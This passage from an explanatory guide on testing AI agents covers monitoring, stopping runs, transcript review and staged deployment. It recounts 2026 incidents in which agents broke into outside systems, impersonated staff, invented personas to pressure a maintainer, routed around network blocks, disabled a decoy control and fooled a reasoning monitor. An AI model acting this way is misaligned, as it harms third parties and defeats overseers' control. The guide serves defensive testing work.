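The claim's grade is therefore "absent." Another 10,000 simulated refunds would not change the grade, because they would only add to evidence that is already strong. If the shop tested the refund cap thoroughly, the grade would rise to "weak," and both of the weak items would then have to improve before it could rise again. For now, the shop has good evidence for a narrower claim, that the agent completes these tasks with these mock tools.

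The grade is not a probability of safety, and strong grades on every item would not prove that the list of evidence was complete. Drawing up that list takes most of the judgement. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient, but a team can't grade an item it never thought of. None of the fifteen kinds of evidence in their framework deals specifically with what the agent believes about its surroundings, though reviewers could treat this as part of the evidence that results transfer to live use. For Mythos 5 before its release, an honest grade for evidence about those beliefs would have been "absent".

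### Using simulated and live tests together

The case for simulation is that it lets testers repeat a dangerous situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Anthropic had to replay the run to learn that a reminder loses its effect after three turns, and no responsible tester would repeat the attack on the real internet.

Simulations, however, contain only what their builders thought to include. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of conduct this severe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar gap with an earlier model. Anthropic reviewed that model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only during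 monitored use afterwards. The institute argues that developers should rely mainly on staged release and live monitoring to keep such systems under control.

Simulation remains useful after an agent enters live use. Live use reveals the situations worth studying, and testers use simulation to find out what causes the behaviour and whether a change has fixed it. Singh and colleagues make the same point about machinery, where testers can't recover an unlogged software fault from a field trial or establish a physical relay's response time from a simulation. Anthropic now includes exercises based on the 2026 incidents in its standard pre-release testing.

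Testers can also start a simulation from a record of live use. Anthropic gave newer models the incident transcripts up to just before a harmful step and sampled what they would do next. Opus 5 always declined at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never declined at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. When Opus 5 ran through the full simulation from the beginning, it did serious harm in 31% of runs. Anthropic cautions that a single step taken from another model's history does not reliably predict how a model would behave in its own.

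## Monitoring a test and stopping it

Good results in earlier tests don't guarantee that an agent will stay within its scope in the next one, so testers also have to watch each run and be able to stop it. Anthropic's pre-release checks, for example, did not reveal what Claude Mythos 5 would do.

### What testers can watch

Suppose the refund agent starts paying customers who haven't complained. A monitor on its tool calls could catch this before any money moves, but a monitor on the database would catch it only afterwards. The table compares the main signals, including sensor readings from machines such as the warehouse robot.

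| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses | How soon it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections to unexpected addresses, large transfers of data | The purpose of traffic on a permitted route | During the connection, or later for unusual patterns |
| Tool calls | A refund above the cap, a command to delete records | Harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking calls | Before the call executes, if the harness waits for the monitor |
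| Changes of state | A payment or user account that nobody authorised | Reading private data, which changes nothing | After the change, at the next check |
| Visible reasoning | A stated plan to go outside the task | Plans the model doesn't write down | Before the action, if a monitor reads the text in time |
| Sensor readings | Too much force or speed, a person inside the robot's cell | Anything without a working, calibrated sensor | Often within milliseconds |

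General security monitoring can detect a problem without showing what caused it. UK AISI discovered its live incident through unusual outgoing data, and its staff then had to read the transcript to learn what the agent had done.

Tool calls are easier to interpret, but their meaning depends on the test. Anthropic checked whether the filters on its public products would have stopped three of its four incidents. The filters that block dangerous hacking requests would have stopped all three within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would have stopped a legitimate hacking test just as quickly, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. A monitor for a hacking test has to judge whether the target is permitted, so testers need to give it a list of permitted targets.

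### Monitoring visible reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used this method mainly on its staff's coding agents. It has since extended the method to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. The monitors check tool calls and sequences of activity as well as reasoning. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

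That estimate comes from applying a monitor to an incident that OpenAI already understood, and the company acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches of old transcripts. The models involved also wrote very openly about trying to deceive automatic scorers, but AISI's study of cheating showed that models aren't always this open.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's claim that the surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's incident, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the model eventually wrote about the harm in its reasoning. The actions alone did not trigger the monitor. Testers would do better to check each transcript both with and without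 the reasoning.

METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### Blocking, alarms and later review

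A blocking monitor checks an action before the harness carries it out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced new security measures after Anthropic's incidents. A Reuters report by Mrinmay Dey quotes the company's description of a monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the first three incidents, the ones it has studied in depth.

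Ending the task matters because an agent may keep going after an action is blocked. Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode that refuses a dangerous action, tells the agent why and lets it carry on. In retrospective tests, this mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. After three refusals in a row, the product prompts the user for a decision. An unattended test has no user to respond, so the harness should end the run or alert someone.

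When a monitor blocks a legitimate action by mistake, the rest of the run changes, and the score then reflects both the agent and the monitor. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a paper on monitors for hacking agents, describes a design that sends blocked calls to a person for approval. Under this design, a false alarm only delays a legitimate call, but a violation the monitor misses still happens. People who receive too many requests may also start approving them without much thought.

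Mistakes matter less when an alarm leaves the agent running than when it stops the agent. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, tested monitors on 236 of R-Judge's recorded logs. One set-up used a fast check and sent 9% of the logs for slower analysis. It caught 103 of the 125 risky logs but flagged 35 of the 111 safe ones. Using the slower analysis for every log caught 91 risky logs and flagged 20 safe ones. *CT0* recommends the first set-up for requesting a review, but not for interrupting a live agent.

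Review after the run can't prevent harm, but the reviewer has the whole transcript and more time to read it. This makes it easier to notice harm that builds up over many steps. The reviewer can also find that a score is wrong or that an earlier run left something behind that testers need to remove.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose a test produces 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are out of scope. A monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is

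95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

More generally, if *q* is the share of actions that are out of scope, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

precision = *qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

When *q* is very small, the false-alarm rate matters most. Catching all 100 out-of-scope actions would add only five true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

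Published tests of monitors can hide this problem because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, misuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real use. In *CT0*, more than half of the logs were risky, so about 75% of the first set-up's alarms were true. In a million logs with only 100 risky ones, the same error rates would produce about 82 true alarms and 315,000 false ones.

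If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the 10,094 alarms in the example would take about 841 hours. Suppose a slower model first reads the transcript around each alarm and passes on 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. People would then check about 86 true alarms and 200 false ones, which would take roughly 24 hours. Precision would rise to 30%, but the system would miss about 14 out-of-scope actions instead of five. The calculation also assumes that the second model can correct the first monitor's mistakes. It would help less if the same bad excuse misled both.

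Testers can also base the maximum false-alarm rate on how many alarms people have time to check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites earlier work in which people could review only 2% of runs. If staff can check 500 false alarms per million actions, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than 0.05%. Some monitors can't reach such a low rate at any setting and need another stage or a different design.

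Sending only uncertain steps to a second stage can also reduce computing costs. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene in an agent's run, a check that used little computing power settled 74.2% of steps, and a language model judged the uncertain 25.8%. The model's share changed little as the proportion of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%, because most of the workload came from ordinary activity. With a 25.8% share, a million steps would still require about 258,000 calls to the model.

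Counting actions separately makes some monitors look worse than they are, because a single alarm may be enough to stop a run in which an agent acts out of scope 20 times. Grouping alarms by run helps reviewers notice when several come from the same run. But grouping would not have helped much with the monitor that flagged 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because at the example's false-alarm rate, a harmless run of the same length would have produced about as many alarms.

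### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic looked for past incidents in two stages. To save time, it had an AI agent search for transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It then scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident. It is safer to start from the test platform's complete list of runs, because a scan can't find incidents in transcripts that the search missed.

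Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for review. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken people about 770,000 hours at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

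This is good evidence that such incidents were rare among Anthropic's transcripts, but it doesn't show how many the search would miss. A search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 6% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would find them all about 24% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the search. The first scan looked only for internet access, so it could have missed misconduct that stayed within a company's own network.

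### Inspect Scout and Transect

CAISI found it infeasible to read every transcript by hand when it searched for cheating. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, for this kind of work. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's scanners, which turn part of a transcript into a result such as "refusal: yes". A scanner can search for words or put a question to a language model. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs of test awareness and attempts to use missing tools.

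In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which a model scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises. They first read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes declined to continue. A scanner for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and gave it the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

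The language model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions. Scanners may also report something that isn't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant passage reduces this problem and lets a person check the finding.

Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing a scanner's results with human labels before relying on the scanner. The comparison should include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, because testers can't find what it missed by checking only the ones it flagged. Testers should repeat the comparison whenever they change the model behind the scanner.

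Transcript review can also expose faults in a test environment. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm showed agents a folder path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this revealed to agents that they were being tested.

Scout is most useful for asking the same question about many transcripts. AISI says its newer open-source tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking the transcript matters because a summary can leave out an action or misstate the reason for it.

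### One alert, from signal to notice

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service Artifactory. Responders had to work out whether the cause was a fault, an outside attacker or one of the company's own tests. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but at that stage they had no evidence connecting it with Hugging Face.

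OpenAI began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents took control of the machine running one of the service's containers and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. By the next day, OpenAI had also blocked new runs of the evaluation. In UK AISI's incident, staff ended every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert, though that evaluation was much smaller.

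Stopping the runs left the agents' changes in place. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 package stores that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

Wiping a machine also destroys evidence, so responders need to copy its disks and logs first. The agents had left files in an account on an outside service, and OpenAI preserved these while arranging to remove them from public view. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found the account in its own investigation. If OpenAI had deleted the files instead of preserving them, it might have taken longer to learn whom to notify. Even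 so, its notice came a week after the intrusion had ended.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had stopped all work using the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down. To stop a model everywhere, a company needs an up-to-date list of every copy and every job that uses it.

### Who can stop a run

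Stopping an agent doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or paying a refund into a customer's bank account. Testers have to go through the log of tool calls, reverse what they can and tell the people affected by the rest. A robot arm may drop its load if someone just cuts the power, so its stop command has to leave it in a safe position.

Whoever receives an alarm needs the authority to stop the run immediately, without asking the team waiting for the results. They also need a working stop command and a clear rule for doubtful cases. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run could continue even though they had traced an alert to it. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. For the most severe alarms, the company alerts staff at any hour and lets them end the experiment.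 It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff take another 30 minutes to decide to pause the agent, an agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 360 more calls before the pause, and a thousand such agents could make 360,000. Alerting a person is therefore too slow to prevent irreversible actions, which require a monitor that can block them or a firm limit on the agent's permissions.

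Restarting a test should require more approval than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can expose outsiders to the same fault again, while a mistaken stop usually wastes some computing time and loses a result. OpenAI is clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Whoever approves a restart should be accountable for the risk and shouldn't depend on the test's results. If an outside partner runs the test, the contract should let both organisations stop it.

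## What can go wrong on live systems

Some testers deliberately give an agent internet access. The safety of people outside the test then depends on how the agent behaves and on any limits the testers have put on its access.

### The case for live access

Real attackers and office workers can use the internet to look up documentation or download tools. An agent without a connection has only what the testers provided, so a low score may mean only that a tool was missing. UK AISI left the internet open in its hacking tests for this reason. It wanted to measure what models could do in the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and it says the practice was common among testers.

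Copies also go out of date. If an airline changes its fare rules in June, a test on a copy made in March doesn't show whether an agent can book correctly under the new rules. Agents can also sometimes tell that a site is a copy, and may then behave differently. A live test avoids both problems and can produce situations that nobody thought to simulate. For example, in July 2026 UK AISI's agents directed their efforts at real people, which UK AISI had not expected.

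Most of these benefits, however, require much less than an open connection. An agent that downloads tools only needs to read from a few sites, and cached web pages are enough for much research. Only tests of how an agent deals with strangers require the ability to contact them, and even then actors or staff could often play the strangers. For each kind of access, testers can ask which results they would lose without it.

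### People who never agreed to take part

If the shop tests its refund agent on a real mail server with invented customers, one of the invented addresses may belong to a real person. That person would then receive a message about a kettle they never bought, perhaps with another customer's order details in it. The email would remain after the shop deleted the sandbox at the end of the run, and the recipient wouldn't know whom to complain to about a test they never agreed to.

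*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents a larger case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki. The researchers' best guess is that the agents had a timed research task and permission to read the internet but not to write on it. The agents found a way to write anyway, and they asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, and they are unsure whether the runs were for training or testing. They believe these agents were separate from the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

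People had edited that wiki 20 times in the previous decade. Now its moderators had to deal with thousands of machine-written posts, which stayed up after the runs ended. The agents had been investigating their own environment and writing about it in public. Testers can't reset a public wiki the way they can reset an internal message board like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

Data can also leak to the tester. An agent that gets into somebody's database may copy personal records into its transcript, as one of Anthropic's models did when it downloaded a company's user records. The tester then holds data it never wanted, in files that staff and other AI models will read during the investigation.

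Someone also has to answer for what the agent did. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A commentator quoted by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, wrote that a deliberate intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would likely be a criminal violation of the act and would eventually bring an indictment or sanctions. It is hard to establish that the intrusion was deliberate, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An agent can't stand trial, so a court would probably look at what the people who ran the test knew and how they responded to warnings. Testers who opened a connection on purpose, or restarted a test after an incident, may be held more responsible than testers who misread a setting.

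### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

The evaluation by UK AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines kept the agents away from UK AISI's other systems, but the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests. The agents reached strangers through the internet access the testers had given them, without breaking out of a sandbox.

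Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs. Most were part of one sustained attempt by a Claude Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

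| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

UK AISI's security staff were alerted on the morning of 28 July because a test machine was sending data through an anonymity network, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team soon found the malicious code on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The staff reacted quickly, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, and the evaluation had no live monitoring. If the agent had used only ordinary web traffic, the general monitoring might have taken longer to detect the behaviour.

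UK AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agent persistently pursued a difficult goal and kept looking for new routes, some of which involved deceiving people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the range without going outside the task. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the range as intended. UK AISI also faults itself for being too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access, a risk it had accepted with earlier, weaker models.

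The instructions also had a gap. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it set no rules for using the internet. GitHub and its users were in neither group. A human contractor would understand that they still weren't targets. UK AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to keep them within their users' intentions, needed to be told this. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, which OpenAI says it took while looking for a way into the simulated range, suggest that the gap mattered for more than Mythos 5.

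People outside the institute limited the harm. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it despite pressure from the invented colleagues. A member of the public who suspected a file opened it only inside an isolated environment. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. For the testers this was luck, because UK AISI could not control how carefully a stranger would read the code.

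Afterwards, UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. It also planned an independent review by METR, and Anthropic announced that it would assess its model's transcripts. On 23 October UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and identifies lessons about model behaviour and oversight. Much of the first report was about the set-up, whereas the new title places part of the fault in the model. This affects what testers should do next, because a better prompt and a filtered connection would correct the set-up, but a model with the same tendencies could act on them in any job where it has an internet connection.

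### Why ten runs in 122 is not a failure rate

The rate of 10 in 122 runs (8.2%) doesn't show how often AI products attack third parties. UK AISI had switched off filters that the public versions keep on. The task was a long hacking exercise, unlike everyday requests such as tidying a spreadsheet, and a mistake in the prompt sometimes made it look impossible. To estimate a product's rate, testers would need to run it on a sample of the jobs customers give it, with its own safeguards and permissions.

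The 8.2% also depends on how UK AISI divided the runs among the models. If *wᵢ* is model *i*'s share of the runs and *pᵢ* is the share of its runs with an out-of-scope action, the overall rate is

*p* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*.

Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The overall rate would have been higher if the evaluation had included more Mythos 5 runs, even with every model behaving the same way. The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to tell much about any one of them. A model that acted out of scope in a quarter of its runs would still have no incidents in nine independent runs about 7.5% of the time.

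For Mythos 5's 9 out of 43 runs, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. But these runs, like those in OpenAI's tests, were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

In the most extreme case, one Mythos 5 agent would have started the misconduct by itself and the other eight would have followed it. The independent evidence would then be one event in 43 runs, with an interval from under 1% to about 12%. The two intervals barely overlap, though they come from the same transcripts. The truth probably lies between these two extremes, and finding it requires tracing which runs used material from earlier ones.

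Even that wouldn't produce a stable rate, because in linked runs the chance of misconduct changes as the test goes on. The first agent finds no messages on GitHub, while the fiftieth may find accounts ready to use. A longer evaluation could therefore have a higher rate than a short one with the same model and task. Still, this one well-documented incident is enough to establish that Mythos 5 could keep up such conduct for days without anyone asking for it.

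### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

UK AISI's agents were doing a hacking exercise with their filters off, but a series of tests in October 2026 suggests that similar problems could arise in ordinary work. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems (ten, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*) in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. In the prompt, it repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

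Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in which agents probed its live site and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI says the agents accessed no private data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* dates the first event to 20 October, when about 40 agents began looking for administrators' credentials and private evaluation records. Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, which may cover a longer period.

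Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI had placed on the site. The requests averaged three or four a second, which a web server can handle easily. The messages were a greater burden, since reading them at one minute each would take a person about eight hours. The hotline also changed the experiment by giving the agents a new way to approach people, so the number of impersonation attempts partly reflects Epoch AI's response.

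Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. It hadn't asked for permission beforehand. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs responded by blocking individual paths on a network that was otherwise open. When it blocked the first route, an agent found another. A stricter filter then stopped direct connections, but an agent fetched public pages from the site through an outside service.

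Agents also used a shared store of software packages to post messages to each other. OpenAI had found the same weakness in its own infrastructure. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, one agent posted a way to bypass the restrictions, and another used it to obtain credentials and finish the task.

News reports attribute all this to Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. The identification comes only from Trajectory Labs, and TecnoAndroid notes that Epoch AI hasn't verified it independently. Epoch AI could see the requests arriving at its site but couldn't tell on its own which model was producing them. The attribution is plausible because Trajectory Labs was running the agents, but Google or an outside reviewer would still need to confirm it from the logs.

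If Trajectory Labs is right about the set-up, the model's built-in protections were on and its task was to look up answers to mathematics problems, so agents can attack an outsider's site even without switched-off filters and a hacking prompt. The other half of UK AISI's explanation looks stronger, because both tests combined internet access with a task that was impossible or seemed so. The order never to give up makes the October result hard to generalise, although people sometimes give agents similar instructions for long jobs.

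Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs denies asking the models to break in or to impersonate anyone. The company admits that it should have obtained Epoch AI's permission and added more protections. On 2 November it suspended all its safety tests, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

### Tests with the owner's consent

Unlike in the first two events, Epoch AI had agreed to take part in the third, on 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents behaved much as before. They made more than 65,000 requests to the decoy, tried again to attack the site's database and impersonated more people.

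Once Epoch AI had consented, its staff knew what the traffic was and whom to call about it, and the decoy let them record the agents' attempts without putting real data at risk. On 20 October they had set up similar measures during what must have looked like an ordinary attack. Companies that hire people to break into their networks usually sign a contract that lists the systems the testers may touch, the hours of the test and a contact who can stop it.

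Permission from one owner covers only that owner's systems. On 23 October, an agent reached Epoch AI's pages through an outside service that was not part of the arrangement. GitHub was in a similar position in July, and it has confirmed that some actions by UK AISI's agents broke its terms of service. An agent with open internet access can involve a new company at every step, and no tester can get consent from all of them in advance. Consent therefore works best with a network rule that restricts the agent to systems whose owners have agreed.

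The simplest arrangement is for testers to own the system they test. In July, a few weeks before its incident, UK AISI's engineering team described using leading models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Any damage would have been to the institute's own systems, and the staff who could repair it were on hand.

A laboratory can also test its own live agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies from such a test. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and gave them access they shouldn't have had. Others got stuck in loops, used computing resources without limit or passed defamatory claims to other agents. One agent, faced with a conflict over confidential information, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client and didn't properly check whether the sensitive information was gone. A test using a mock mailbox with a working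 delete button would have missed that failure. The case studies show that such failures can happen but don't measure their frequency.

### Which remedies would have helped

UK AISI used to grant internet access by default in its cyber ranges, but now requires staff to justify it. It is also adding the kind of fine-grained network controls to the ranges that it already had in all its other evaluations. Its 1 October update covers its security changes and the work that remained.

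Filtered access would probably have prevented the worst of the July incident. The agents needed to download tools, and a connection that only allowed downloads from approved sources would have given them no way to open accounts or message a maintainer. The October tests show why the filter should be an allow-list. Trajectory Labs blocked one route to one site at a time and left the rest of the internet open, so the agents only had to find a route it had missed. An allow-list would have closed those routes too, provided that no approved service passed requests on to other sites.

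Stating a test's scope takes almost no effort, and both tests would have benefited from a better statement. An instruction such as "contact no person and change nothing outside these networks" would have settled the question that UK AISI's prompt left open. It would also make the results easier to interpret, because testers could distinguish an agent that ignored a clear rule from one that misjudged a vague one. Testers can't rely on the instruction for containment, however. In Anthropic's replays of an earlier incident, a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within three turns, and UK AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

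UK AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it in the intended way. These checks can't help when an experiment deliberately uses an impossible task, as Trajectory Labs' did. Such experiments belong in a sealed environment, because the testers are creating conditions in which they expect an agent to misbehave. Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation for this kind of evaluation, even when the test is unrelated to hacking.

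It tried this in its last experiments, where the agents had no internet access but their environment contained a fake control that appeared to block the connection. Agents disabled the control in all three complete runs. Because it was a decoy, disabling it did not give them internet access, so the testers learned, without putting anyone at risk, that the agents were willing to do it. TecnoAndroid wrongly presents this as a failure of isolation. Three runs are too few to estimate how often agents would disable the control, since an agent that did so only half the time would still do so in all three runs of one such experiment in eight.

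UK AISI also changed its approach after the live incident in July. Its September study of GPT-6 Astra measured the same kind of conduct, unrequested supply-chain attacks, using only simulated targets. The institute might not have thought to build that simulation without the incident.

None of these measures helps outsiders who don't know that an agent has acted on their systems. UK AISI notified the people its agents had contacted and published its findings, but it decided for itself what to disclose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists disclosure standards among the questions that the summer's incidents leave open for policymakers and developers. KQED pointed out that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, didn't necessarily mean they had had no similar incidents. As long as disclosure is voluntary,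 the number of published incidents depends partly on which organisations look for incidents and are willing to disclose them.

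## Moving from simulation to live use, and who must permit it

A team can move an agent from a sealed sandbox to live accounts by widening its access gradually, so that new kinds of mistake appear while people can still correct them. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, recommended this in joint guidance with the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep reassessing them. The software vendor TinyFish quotes a passage advising organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

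### Five stages

A software agent usually moves from simulation to live use in five stages, though teams divide the path differently. Staged flight tests follow the same logic. The table applies the five stages to the refund agent.

| Stage | What is newly exposed | Evidence needed to advance | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing outside the test | Good results on ordinary, hostile and impossible complaints, with a sample of scores checked by hand | Not applicable |
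| Isolated real software | The host computer and any shared services | The same results with real mail and database programs, and a stop command that works | The agent crosses the boundary, or mishandles errors that the mock tools never produced |
| Shadow mode | Real customers' data, and the agent to real customers' messages | Sound decisions on recent mail, including the cases where agent and staff disagreed | Personal data leaks, or a common kind of complaint turns out to be missing from the tests |
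| Approval for each action | Customers and money, through an employee's decision | Few corrections, from staff who reliably catch planted mistakes | Staff approve planted mistakes, or the agent acts without approval |
| Limited independent action | Customers and money, up to a cap | To raise the cap, a long record at the present one, with random audits | An out-of-scope action, a rise in reversed refunds, or a new model |

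*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) advises teams to base release decisions on how the agent worked as well as on its results. Its measures include how often the agent breaks a constraint and how complete its records are. If 3% of the refund agent's runs have gaps in their logs, it isn't ready to advance even with no known wrong refunds, because some may have gone unrecorded.

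Shadow mode is a fair test of only the agent's first decision on each complaint. Suppose the agent would have asked for a photograph of the kettle, but the employee refunded it immediately. The customer's next message responds to the employee, so nobody learns what would have happened if the agent had asked. When the agent and an employee disagree, the agent isn't always wrong, so reviewers should judge these cases without knowing who made which decision.

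Approval protects customers only if employees are paying attention. The shop can test this by adding deliberately wrong refunds to the agent's proposals. If employees approve 10 of 50 planted mistakes, they will probably approve about a fifth of the agent's own mistakes, provided the agent's mistakes are about as easy to spot.

It helps to write down the conditions for returning to an earlier stage before each stage begins. Otherwise, after each incident, the people who want the agent in service will decide whether it was serious enough to go back. Monitoring also has to continue after the last stage, and the methods for it are immature. Drawing on a literature review and three workshops from 2025, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reports repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents in live use.

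### What a clean record proves

Advancing often depends on a run of tests without a serious failure. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The probability of no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

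*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. After 30,000, it is about 0.01%. A shop with eight complaints a day handles 2,920 a year, so it could expect up to 29 mishandled complaints a year at the first limit, and up to about one every three and a half years at the second. The true rate could be lower than either limit, since an agent that never fails would produce the same record.

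One failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the team can't drop the failed run and keep the other 299, because those runs tested an earlier version of the agent.

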